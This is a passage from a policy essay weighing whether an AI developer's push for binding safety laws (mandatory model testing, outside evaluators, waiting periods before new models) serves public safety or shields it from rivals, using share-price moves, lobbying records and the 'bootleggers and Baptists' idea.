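The fall in share prices after the elections doesn't show that investors dislike safety measures. Limits on data centres mostly concern electricity bills, land and water, and would cut chip sales even without any model testing. Elections also change what investors expect on taxes, trade and other matters. The whole market fell, so AI rules can't account for all of the decline.

Anthropic's rise had several other possible causes. The index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at the end of that day, which forced funds that track those indexes to buy them. The price had risen about 11% on the previous Friday and was up more than 3% before trading opened on Monday, according to EconoTimes' *ANT Climbs as MSCI’s Dec. 1 Anthropic Addition Approaches* (2026). MarketBeat's *Anthropic PBC (NASDAQ:ANT) Stock Jumps 15.9%* also mentions an optimistic revenue estimate,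 and lists the delay as bad news for the shares. Tech Trenches put the rise at about 7% that morning, so more than half of the gain came later in the day, as the deadline for index funds approached.

Investors had also known since October about a delay of more than a month. If they priced it in then, they learned from the November announcement only that the delay was slightly longer and that Anthropic wanted stricter laws. Some may have bought shares because they expected those laws to hold back Anthropic's rivals.

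A better test would use several delays announced on days without other major news, and compare each company's shares with those of similar companies. If a developer's shares fell 3% on such a day while its rivals' rose 1%, investors would seem to expect the developer to lose customers because of the delay. The test would measure only expectations about profits, since a shareholder who thinks a delay is bad for her investment can still think it is good for the world.

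Investors' opinions may matter less at Anthropic than at most public companies. Its founders keep control through a special class of share, according to Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi. A lower share price could still make it harder for the company to raise money or attract staff it pays partly in shares.

### Two readings of the call for binding rules

Anthropic asks for laws that would restrict its own work. Its proposals include mandatory tests, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a waiting period of about 60 to 90 days before a much more powerful model may help build the next one. OpenAI's leaders published proposals on the same day as Amodei's November essay. They wanted limits on how far AI may surpass people, which developers could raise as safety methods improved. They also wanted common standards so that careful companies wouldn't lose out to less careful ones. According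 to UA.News, they didn't explain what governments should do or what would happen to companies that broke the rules.

The companies may be trying to solve the five-firm problem with a law that makes all of them delay. Amodei argued in September that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". He added that some forms of coordination are legally difficult without government support. Rivals who agree among themselves to hold back products may break competition law.

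The other reading is that the leading companies want protection from cheaper rivals. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to shape official rules for its own benefit. Freedom Bunker reported that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that rules for laboratories with many lawyers would let those laboratories write the rules and keep others out.

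The costs of a rule can favour large companies. Suppose the required tests cost $50 million a year. Anthropic had revenue of nearly $17 billion in a single quarter of 2026, so the tests would take less than 0.1% of its yearly revenue. They would take half the revenue of a start-up that earned $100 million a year.

Amodei's own proposals partly address this objection. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he asked for mandatory tests only for models above a computing-power threshold, which would spare most start-ups. The tests could still discourage smaller companies from building their own frontier models.

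The economist Alex Tabarrok is sceptical for another reason, according to UA.News: he argues that companies usually capture regulators slowly and behind closed doors, while the debate over AI is public and most people are wary of the industry. But companies also lobby in private. In October 2026 someone leaked a bill that Anthropic had drafted and shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, said the draft put the company's published ideas into legislative language and left out some of what it wanted. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026), Mowshowitz quotes him and replies that a company that circulates a bill is telling lawmakers what it would accept.

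The two motives can also exist together, since a rule can reduce a shared danger and also raise the profits of the companies that asked for it. In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle called such alliances "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally.

### Evidence that would separate the motives

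A company might support regulation in general either to protect the public or to protect itself. The specific rules it supports are better evidence of its motive, especially where a rule that protects the public differs from one that protects the company.

| Detail | Expected if the aim is shared safety | Expected if the aim is protection from rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Every developer of dangerous models, and few others | Small developers too, whatever their models can do |
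| Cost to the company | Rules stricter than its current practice | Rules it already meets |
| State laws and lawsuits | They remain in force | Weak federal rules replace them |
| Private lobbying | It matches public statements | It asks for weaker or more selective rules |
| Support over time | It continues when the company's position changes | It fades when the rules start to help rivals |

The evidence is mixed. Anthropic voluntarily waits 14 days but asks for a law that would require it to wait 60 to 90. A rule about models that advance the frontier would also apply first to the leading company. In the November essay, Amodei opposed replacing state safety laws with a federal ceiling, and he didn't want compliance with a federal law to shield companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted only protection would have little reason to oppose either measure.

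However, he took these positions after critics had attacked the leaked bill. One of Anthropic's top lobbyists had promised to revise it, including the part on whether federal rules would override state laws. The November essay may reflect what the company always wanted or its response to criticism. Later drafts could help show which, particularly any that Anthropic didn't expect the public to see.

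Outside evaluators could also publish the planned and actual dates of training runs, with the reasons for each change, so that people could check whether a company accepts the delays it claims to accept for safety. A law would be a harder test. Once officials had to set the thresholds for which models it covers, companies would have to say which of their own models should be included, and their rivals would have good reason to point out self-serving answers.
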